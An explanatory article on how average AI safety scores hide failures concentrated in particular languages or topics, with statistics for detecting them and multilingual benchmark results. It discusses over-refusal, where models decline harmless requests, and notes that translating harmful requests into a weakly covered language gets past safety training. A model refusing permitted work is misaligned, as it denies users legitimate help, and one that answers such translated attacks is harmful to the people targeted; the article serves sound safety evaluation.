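# How average AI safety scores hide concentrated failures, and how those failures are found

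## What an average safety score says and what it leaves out

A large language model writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. Developers train these models to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud or building a weapon, and to answer the rest. Before a release, they test how well the training worked by sending the model hundreds or thousands of prompts, scoring every answer and publishing the share that passed. That share is an aggregate score, the average result over all items in the test. An item is a prompt and the rule for scoring the answer.

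An aggregate safety score shows how often a model failed, but not on what kinds of requests. A model that scores 96% may fail occasionally on every kind of request, or it may fail almost every time in one language and rarely in the others. Researchers look for concentrated failures by running search algorithms, computing statistics on individual test items, and grouping failures that testers have already collected.

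### How evaluators compute the scores

A benchmark, or standard test, is a dataset paired with a scoring metric, according to the definition adopted in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). For a safety test, the dataset is a list of prompts. Scoring is harder because there are many answers and they are free text, so evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that reads each answer and returns a verdict. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI used language models to check whether each answer broke the company's policies.

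Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J. It returns 1 when the answer R to a harmful prompt P meets the criteria for a successful attack, and 0 when it does not. In the simplest case, with one answer to each of n prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average verdict:

ASR = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

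The other common scores are also a count divided by the number of items. They differ in which prompts they use and what the judge counts.

| Score | Prompts | What the judge counts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Harmful | Answers that give the harmful content |
| Harmless response rate, or safe completion rate | Harmful | Answers that do not help with the harm |
| Refusal rate | Harmful, harmless or both | Answers that decline the request |
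| Over-refusal rate | Harmless | Answers that decline the request |
| Accuracy | Questions with a known answer | Correct answers |

Safety reports give accuracy mainly for tests with an answer key. Some questions in BBQ, a common test of social bias, are about which of two people who often go to the gym is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.

Refusal rate and attack success rate do not add up to 100%. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), the model GPT-6 Luna had an attack success rate of 2.7% but explicitly refused only 46.0% of requests. About half of its answers were counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks. Different evaluators produced the two rates, so we can't tell from them what those answers contained.

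A high refusal rate is not good in itself, since it rises when a model refuses more poisoners and also when it refuses more chemistry students. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures over-refusal of benign prompts and compliance with harmful ones separately. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, in sets of three that keep the task fixed and vary only how risky the target protein is. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20, the model that best distinguished between the risk levels, ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

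The score also depends on how the scoring rule is worded. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), the judge was instructed to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language answers as non-refusals unless they clearly decline. A model that produces nonsense in some language will then show a low refusal rate in that language, even though it gave nobody anything harmful. A narrow rule can also miss failures. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examined 1,743 answers in which models did not complete the task. Only 38 were outright policy blocks, and the other 1,705 were softer evasions that an audit looking only for blocks would have missed.

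Judges also make mistakes. If the true attack success rate is α, and the judge flags a share TPR of the harmful answers and a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected score is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, the expected scores are 46% and 60%. The same formula applies to groups within one test, so a judge that misreads one language more than others can make a weak spot appear where there is none or hide a real one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also points out that a keyword rule, a refusal classifier and a judge model may give different rates for exactly the same answers.

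Finally, evaluators have to choose what to average over. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two figures from tests with an automated attacker called Shade: the share of single attempts that succeeded, and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did. In areas such as cybersecurity and influence operations, single attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios. The low per-attempt rate is correct, but the per-scenario rate better reflects the risk from a determined attacker.

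### The overall rate as a weighted average

Every overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in the groups that make up the test. Divide the items into groups that do not overlap. Let w be each group's share of the items and f its failure rate. The overall failure rate F is then

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

This holds whether the prompts are divided by language, topic or anything else. A group can therefore never add more to F than its share of the prompts. If 2.5% of the prompts are in one language, failing all of them adds 2.5 percentage points to F.

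*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, collected 400 answers to open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages and counted explicit refusals. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, or about 16 times in 3,600 answers. Its rates in Swahili (1.50%) and Zulu (2.00%) correspond to six and eight refusals, so two languages with 22% of the answers account for roughly 14 of the 16 refusals. The rate in the other seven languages combined was below 0.1%. These rates and counts are low, but the overall figure does not show that the refusals were concentrated in two languages.

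### Two models with the same score

A safety test might have 2,000 harmful prompts, 50 in each of 40 languages. If the model fails 80 of them, or 4%, the developer reports a score of 96%.

In case A, every prompt has the same 4% chance of failing. The expected number of failures is two per language, and any excess over two is due to chance.

In case B, one language fails 40 of its 50 prompts, or 80%. The other 1,950 prompts also fail 40 times between them, or 2.05%. With these numbers the identity reads

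0.025 × 80% + 0.975 × 2.05% = 2% + 2% = 4%

and the score is again 96%. For speakers of the other 39 languages, the model in case B is in fact the safer one, with about half the failure rate of case A.

Real models show the same effect across individual prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts on versions of the model Llama 2 under 49 settings, sampling each prompt repeatedly. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded began to do so occasionally.

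The difference between the cases matters first because anyone who knows about the weak language in case B can predict where the model will fail. An attacker who translates harmful requests into that language succeeds four times out of five, whereas in case A one request in 25 succeeds, whatever the language. The developer can also use this knowledge, since lowering the weak language's failure rate to that of the other languages would cut the overall rate to 2.05%, while case A offers no obvious place to start improving the model.

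Concentrated failures also affect the same people repeatedly. This matters most when the person asking is the person at risk, as in a conversation about self-harm, or when the model refuses a request it should answer. If a Zulu speaker can't get an answer to a medical question, the model's good record in German doesn't help them.

The test's designers chose the weights in the identity, and real users may send a different mix of requests. If the weak language makes up 20% of the harmful requests that real users send, the failure rate in case B is 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 2.05%, or 17.6%. If it makes up only 0.1% of them, the rate is about 2.1%. In case A, the rate is 4% under any mix of languages. Developers know that tests differ from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on prompts that the company selected because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that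 the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Slices and failure clusters

A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property, such as a language, a topic or a phrasing. The idea predates work on chatbots. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites programs that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. These programs relied on the presence of the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, and they often made errors on patients without one. Those patients are a slice, and errors on them are dangerous because they may still be waiting for treatment.

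A failure cluster is a slice on which the model fails far more often than it does elsewhere. To make this exact, let the loss L be 1 when the model fails an item and 0 when it passes. A slice S is a failure cluster if

E[L | inside S] > E[L | outside S] + ε

where E stands for the expected value and ε is a margin that the evaluator sets. With this loss, each expected value is simply a failure rate. Eyuboglu and colleagues state the condition for a measure on which higher is better, which reverses the signs, and leave the margin to depend on the application. In their own experiments with trained models they set it at 10, with accuracy as the measure.

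In case B, the failure rate is 80% in the weak language and 2.05% outside it, so that language is a failure cluster under any sensible margin. In case A, no language is a failure cluster, because the expected failure rate is 4% in all of them. The model might still fail five of the 50 prompts in one case A language by chance, but this wouldn't make the language a failure cluster, because the definition uses expected rates, not the count from one run.

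The describable property is essential because without it, an evaluator could collect the 80 failed prompts from case A and report a 100% failure rate as a finding. A property such as "prompts in this language" also applies to new prompts, so the evaluator can check the claim on data that wasn't used to find it.

### Diluted and untested failures

Averaging hides a diluted failure when the model fails on a slice included in the test but good results elsewhere outweigh the bad ones. An untested failure occurs on a slice that was never in the test. That slice has zero weight in the average, so the score would be the same whatever its failure rate.

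Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how an average can obscure a large drop in one area. Anthropic tested harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of this 1.67-point gap to one area, illegal substances. If each area had the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's rate in that area would have to be over 13 points lower than Opus 5's to account for most of the gap. Anthropic says that its grading was deliberately strict and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product, Claude.ai, the overall rate was 99.53%.

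Anthropic could find this diluted failure by breaking down results it already had. Those results can't show how the model handles harmful requests in Swahili, because the seven languages tested were Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Testing Swahili would require writing or translating new prompts.

Some failures diluted in an average score are hard to recover because nobody has labelled the property that the failed items share. Test designers routinely record a prompt's language and policy area, but they are less likely to record that it is unusually polite or that its writer claims to be a nurse. Eyuboglu and colleagues call such groups of items hidden slices and designed their search method to find them.

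### What averages are good for

An average over many items has little random error, so small changes are detectable. Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.16 points for Opus 5's 96.34% and ±0.73 for Fable 5.1's 94.67%, so the gap between them is much larger than random error would likely explain. Scores for single groups have much more random error. In the 2,000-prompt test, a failure rate of 4% has a standard error of about 0.4 points over the whole test and 2.8 points within one language.

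Developers need low-noise scores to track progress from one model to the next, and OpenAI presents its scores as a guide to relative performance. It introduced its harder prompts because models already did so well on the older tests that scores had little room to rise. It also cautions against comparing its scores directly with those in its earlier system cards, since policies, graders and datasets change.

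Safety scores are reliable for comparing models on the test that produced them, but less reliable beyond it. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that two tests of refusal often rank the same models differently. They also found a strong tendency for models that did better on refusal to do worse on over-refusal. Fable 5.1 fits that pattern. Without a system prompt, it had the lowest harmless response rate of the five Claude models in Anthropic's comparison and was the only one with no over-refusals.

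## How many tests it takes to see a small failing group

Breaking an average down by group reveals a failing group only if the test has enough prompts from that group. The number needed depends on how common the group is, how often the model fails on it, how similar the prompts are, and how many groups the evaluator compares.

### Groups that a random sample misses

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from real use, and one group of users writes 0.1% of all prompts. Each draw misses the group with probability 0.999, so the chance that all 1,000 miss it is

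0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a group makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts, a random sample of 1,000 contains one prompt from it on average, but 37% of such samples contain none. An evaluator needs 2,995 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one from the group, and 20,000 to include 20 on average.

If the model fails 80% of the group's prompts, as with the weak language in case B, the chance that it passes all five prompts in a five-prompt test is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. An evaluator who can name the group in advance can therefore write a few prompts for it instead of drawing a huge random sample.

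### What zero failures can show

Smaller failure rates are harder to rule out. Suppose a model passes all 20 prompts in some language. If its true failure rate there is p, and the prompts are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Passing all 20 tests is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to 13.9%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed.

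The "rule of three" approximates the same bound. For n prompts, taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disaster.

| Prompts, all passed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
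|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each of 40 languages would take 299 straight passes in every language, or 11,960 prompts in total. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520.

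The rule also works for missing groups, but only for one group chosen beforehand. If none of 1,000 random prompts came from that group, it could still make up about 0.3% of use. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) deals with the harder question of how common the largest unseen group could be.

Many evaluators calculate error bars with the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. With zero failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the error bar has no width. With two failures in 20, the interval runs from −3.1% to 23.1%, although a failure rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. The Wilson interval for two failures in 20 is 2.8% to 30.1%.

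### Prompts built from the same template

These bounds assume that prompts are independent. But test designers often write one template, such as a request for a threatening letter to some person, and fill in ten different people. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others, so the tenth version adds little information.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance in results that lies between templates, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for groups in general. It is 0 if the template makes no difference, and 1 if all versions of a template pass or fail together. With m prompts per template, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish described for surveys in 1965:

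design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. For 1,000 prompts from 100 templates of ten, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182, and the error bars should be √5.5 ≈ 2.3 times as wide as they would be if the prompts were independent. Using 100 versions of each template instead of ten would increase the number of prompts to 10,000 but the effective sample size to only about 198.

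Measured correlations vary widely, at least on tests of ability. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of 0.74 on a maths test built from templates. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test with questions generated from industrial maintenance rules, the correlation was about 0.90, and several thousand questions gave as much information as about 130 independent ones.

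A tiny correlation can also matter if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models in a ranking on a test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation was 0.001, giving a design effect of 1.88. For one pair of models, the design effect was 31.5 because the gap between them came mainly from specific subjects.

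### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators don't need to know ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, borrowed clustered standard errors from the social sciences, which account for the correlation using the results themselves:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on prompt i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts from the same template. If both prompts in a pair fail, their scores differ from the average in the same direction, so the product of those differences is positive. If results within templates are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

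Suppose a model fails 40 of 1,000 prompts, and the failures are all ten versions of each of four templates. The ordinary standard error is 0.62 percentage points. The standard error clustered by template is 1.96 points, the same as for 100 independent prompts.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions in ten versions each, mostly translations, it was 1.88 times as large. Safety tests that translate one list of prompts into several languages have the same structure. Sharing prompts makes the overall average less precise, but it helps in comparing two languages, because subtracting the results prompt by prompt removes differences in difficulty that both languages share. Miller recommends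 the same subtraction for comparing two models.

Clustered standard errors need fairly many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors gave error bars that were too narrow on small tests. Qiu examined a related method that resamples whole templates. With 100 maths problems from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, and resampling raised this to 85%. With 40 programming tasks from a single code repository, the resampling intervals never contained the true score because there was only one source to resample.

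Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For scores based on single attempts, this brought coverage on the concentrated tests to between 93% and 98%. But coverage fell as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Safety evaluators use a similar score for persistent attackers, so they should be careful with this correction.

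Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If a model passes all 1,000 prompts from 100 templates, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3% if the prompts are independent and 3.0% if each template counts only once. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the exact formula gives only a rough approximation, and recommends a statistical model that lets the failure rate vary between templates.

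### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Even with independent prompts, an evaluator who searches many groups for the worst one will be misled by chance. Take 50 groups of 20 prompts, with a true failure rate of 5% in every group. A given group has a 1.59% chance of showing four or more failures, which is an observed rate of at least 20%. The chance that at least one of the 50 groups does so is

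1 − (1 − 0.0159)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.55

On average, the worst group in such a test shows a failure rate of about 18%, although its true rate is 5%. It ranked worst by chance, so its failure rate will probably be lower on new prompts. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, and *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022) describes it for medical studies that take the largest observed effect as the true maximum. Larger groups reduce the bias. With 200 prompts per group, the worst of the 50 would show a failure rate of about 9%.

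The bias is smaller when one group really is worse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) simulated trials with 1,000 patients and searched each one for a subgroup that the treatment harmed. The simple estimate overstated the subgroup's relative risk by 10% when the harm was real, and by much more when there was little or no real harm.

An evaluator can require stronger evidence before flagging a group. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons, so a 5% rate becomes 0.1% for each of 50 groups. In the example, a group would then need six failures in 20 prompts to be flagged. A group with a true failure rate of 80% would almost certainly reach that threshold, but one with a true rate of 20% would reach it only about a fifth of the time. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate,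 which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups.

Evaluators can also retest the worst-scoring group on new prompts, because the new results played no part in selecting that group. Retesting matters even more when an algorithm searches thousands of possible groups. In such a search, evaluators can include decoy groups with no real weakness and count how many the algorithm reports.

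### Pulling small groups towards the mean

A hierarchical model adjusts each group's estimate using results from all the groups, on the assumption that they are related. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, describe this as a compromise between estimating every group separately and giving all groups the same rate, and argue that it usually makes separate corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary.

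In a simple version, the estimate for a group is

w × (the group's observed rate) + (1 − w) × (the overall rate)

with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n). Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, σ² is the variance of a single result and n is the number of prompts in the group. A small group has a large σ²/n and therefore a small w, so the model pulls it strongly towards the overall rate.

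Suppose the overall failure rate is 5% and the groups' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. A group with four failures in 20 prompts has an observed rate of 20%, but the weight on that rate, w, is only 0.27, so the estimate is 9%. If the group had 40 failures in 200 prompts, w would be 0.79 and the estimate 17%.

The same calculation can hide a real outlier. If a model fails 16 of 20 prompts in one language, the observed rate is 80%, but the estimate is only 26%. The evaluator usually has to estimate τ from the data, and an outlier makes τ larger. With 49 groups at 5% and one at 80%, τ is about 10 points and the estimate for the outlier rises to about 66%. But a larger τ pulls every group's estimate less strongly toward the average, so a group that shows 20% by chance gets an estimate of about 17%. The formula assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve, and 49 similar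 groups with one extreme group don't fit that assumption.

More detailed statistical models can pull a group's estimate towards those of similar groups. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) does this for groups defined by combinations such as age and sex, and in some settings it estimated performance more accurately than several existing methods. However, it measured accuracy by the average error across groups, which can be low even when the estimate for one group is badly wrong. Evaluators looking for concentrated failures should therefore publish the raw counts next to the adjusted estimates, and retest any group whose raw and adjusted results differ greatly.

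### Random and stratified samples

Stratified sampling avoids some of these problems by fixing the number of prompts from each group in advance. Suppose the rare group again makes up 0.1% of use and the model fails 80% of its prompts and 2% of all others. An evaluator can spend 1,000 prompts in two ways:

| | Random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the rare group | 1 on average | 50 |
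| Chance of no prompts from the rare group | 37% | 0% |
| Standard error of the rare group's failure rate | No useful estimate | 5.7 points |
| Standard error of the overall failure rate | 0.45 points | 0.45 points, after reweighting |

The stratified sample needs reweighting because it contains far too many prompts from the rare group. With 40 failures in the 50 rare prompts and 19 in the other 950, the raw failure rate is 5.9%. The evaluator corrects this by using shares of real use as the weights in the overall average:

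0.001 × 80% + 0.999 × 2% ≈ 2.1%

Stratifying barely reduces the precision of the overall average here because 950 prompts still go to the bulk of real use. The loss is larger when every group gets the same number of prompts. If a test has 50 prompts in each of 40 languages but 60% of real use is in English, the reweighted average depends heavily on the 50 English prompts. With a 2% failure rate in every language, its standard error would be about 1.2 points, compared with 0.3 for a random sample of 2,000. Evaluators who need both the overall average and a rate for each language can add prompts in the most common languages.

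Reweighting can't make up for groups with no prompts. Qiu's programming benchmark has 12 repositories, and a test that takes 40 tasks from one repository can never include the nine repositories with fewer than 40 tasks.

It also cannot correct for unrealistic prompts within a group. Kaur compared two lists of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the lists had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other, but about 0.06 to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the lists may still resemble real attacks. But without evidence linking test prompts to real ones, even a perfect score doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

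## Safety scores broken down by language

Language is one of the easiest properties to break a safety score down by, because test designers can translate the same harmful requests into each language they test. Most studies that have done this since 2023 found higher failure rates in languages other than English. But the size of the gap varies greatly between models and languages, and some of it comes from how evaluators count nonsensical answers.

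### Translated lists of prompts

The MultiJail dataset contains 315 harmful English prompts and their translations into nine other languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that models tested on it gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, as in high-resource ones. XSafety is larger, with 200 prompts for each of 14 safety issues in ten languages (*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, 2026). *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models on XSafety, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, and found that all four were less safe outside English, with the worst results in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese.

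Some newer models show little or no gap. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a set of 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, the maximum, on both. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language set than on the English prompts.

However, English makes up a quarter of the four-language set, so comparing the two scores understates the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 on the full set. Its average in the other three languages was therefore

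(4 × 0.53 − 0.65) / 3 = 0.49

which is 0.16 below English, not 0.12. The drop could also come from a single language. In that case, the model would score 0.17 in that language and 0.65 in the other three.

*MSTS* (2025) tested MiniCPM-2.6, a model that accepts images as well as text, with 200 prompts per language. The model gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time in English and 7.5% of the time on average in ten other languages. But the rate in Hindi was 36.5%, or 73 unsafe answers out of 200. The other nine languages had 77 unsafe answers between them, a rate of 4.3%. Hindi therefore accounted for most of the gap between English and the ten-language average.

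In speech models, the safety gap between languages depends mainly on the developer. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight systems in five languages and found unsafe answers 5.1% of the time in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Open models caused most of the difference. One of them, Voxtral, gave unsafe answers 28% of the time in Spanish and French, 15 percentage points above its English rate. No proprietary system exceeded 3.1% overall.

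The data company Welo Data tested harmful prompts in 79 languages for its *Global Security Blind Spots*, and unsafe answers increased most in certain language families, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer Across Languages*. English is not always the safest language, though. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, three of the 14 models scored slightly higher on the four-language set than in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that attack success rates alone can't explain the differences between languages, because they combine the effects of several factors.

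### Prompts written for each country

Translated English prompts miss harms specific to one country. South Korea, for example, has a system of lump-sum housing deposits called *jeonse*, which fraudsters exploit in ways that an American test would not cover. For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore created separate prompts for ten countries, using one language per country. Language models generated candidate prompts, and two native speakers per country chose among them.

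Each country has 450 harmful prompts, three versions each of 150 requests. Choi and colleagues kept only versions that had already succeeded against another model, so the attack success rates are probably much higher than they would be for plain requests. They tested ten leading models on every country's prompts. The table gives the attack success rates for six of these models in three of the countries, and each model's average over all ten countries.

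| Model | United States (English) | South Korea (Korean) | UAE (Arabic) | Ten-country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1% | 29.1% | 40.4% | 18.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 38.9% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 45.3% | 63.8% | 47.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 92.0% |

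An evaluator who used only the American prompts would rate Grok 4.20 slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.6. But Grok's lowest failure rate in the other nine countries, 21.1% in Japan, equals Opus's highest in any country. Opus's average also hides a concentration of failures in the UAE prompts, which make up a tenth of the test but more than a third of Opus's failures.

These differences are too large to be chance. Even if the three versions of a request always passed or failed together, leaving 150 independent items per country, the standard error of Opus's rate in the UAE would be 3.3 points. The cause is less clear. The models may be weaker in Arabic, or the UAE prompts may be harder, since each country has its own. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate language from country. Llama 4 Maverick did far better in the UAE than anywhere else, so the models don't all do worst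 in the same country.

### Refusals in four West African languages

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, compared English with Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The test has 14 harmful requests per language, each paired with an English request that has the same aim. Faruna sent them to Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and summarised the results with a measure called refusal centroid drift (RCD). If R(English) is the refusal rate in English and R(L) is the rate in language L, then

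RCD(L) = 1 − R(L) / R(English)

A drift of 0 means the model refuses as often as it does in English, and a drift of 1 means it never refuses. The word "centroid" refers to a hypothesis about the model's internal activity, but the measure uses only refusal rates.

| Language | Refusal rate (approximate) | Published drift | Drift from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
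| Igbo | 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The published values don't match the formula. They are simple differences between the two refusal rates, such as 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 for Igala.

Faruna notes that the drift is smallest in Yoruba, which has the most text online, and largest in Igala, which has very little. But 14 prompts are too few to rank the four languages. The 95% Wilson intervals for the Igala and Yoruba refusal rates overlap: 16% to 61% for Igala (about five refusals in 14) and 33% to 79% for Yoruba (about eight in 14).

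The gap between English and Igala is probably too large to be due to chance, but language may not be the only cause. The English requests are blunt, while those in the other languages have a cultural or historical framing. Faruna considers language the dominant factor but gives no separate refusal rate for framed requests in English. The scoring program detects refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", so it may count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. It also treats answers of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals, even if they are nonsense.

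### When incomprehension looks like safety

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't help with it. Suppose a model gives intelligible answers to 30% of the harmful requests in some language, and half of those answers are harmful. The attack success rate is 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%, which looks fairly good. If the next version gives intelligible answers to every request, and half of them are still harmful, the rate will rise to 50%.

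*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that poor comprehension lowered apparent attack success in Yoruba. The model Aya 101 had an attack success rate of 60% in English, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts. Refusal rates fell too, from as high as 69% in English to as low as 0% in Yoruba, because a model usually has to understand a request to refuse it. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model was safe in Yoruba from attack success alone, or dangerous from refusals alone.

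Some evaluators now count these answers separately. *RedVox* calls them "safe by accident", and they made up 9.9% of answers from GPT-realtime2, the safest speech model in its comparison. Choi and colleagues report a "neutral-safe rate", the share of answers that are irrelevant or incoherent. It was close to zero for the ten leading models but often high among 27 models built for particular countries. Of the seven country-specific models with attack success rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than proper refusals.

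*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into the scoring of a much larger test. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with roughly 2,000 prompts per language. The model Grok 3 wrote about 500 scenarios for each language, set in countries where people speak it, and two harmless and two harmful prompts in English for each scenario. In one Swahili scenario, about fraudsters who impersonate aid organisations, a harmless prompt asks how to register a charity and a harmful one asks for a phishing email. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and native speakers corrected them. Because every prompt exists in both English and an African language, results in the two languages can be compared on the same local content.

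A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then sorted each answer by what it did:

- It helped with a harmless request.
- It refused or redirected a harmful request, and showed that the model had recognised the problem.
- It avoided harm only because it was incoherent, irrelevant, incomplete or in the wrong language. Azime and colleagues call this incidental non-assistance.
- It gave harmful help.
- It refused a harmless request.
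- It fitted none of these descriptions clearly.

The judge also scored safety and language quality. These are the average scores for six of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
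| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The judge gives no safety credit for an incoherent answer, so a low safety score doesn't necessarily mean the model gave harmful help. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score drops by 44 points in the African languages, but its language score drops by 66, so unusable answers probably explain much of the fall in safety. Azime and colleagues report that incidental non-assistance was frequent in the African languages. Training two smaller models on their examples turned some of it into proper refusals.

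The African-language scores are also averages, taken over ten languages with very different amounts of training text. MADLAD, a large collection of web text, has about 2,400 megabytes of Swahili but only 5 of Wolof. A model could score well on average and still fail badly in Wolof.

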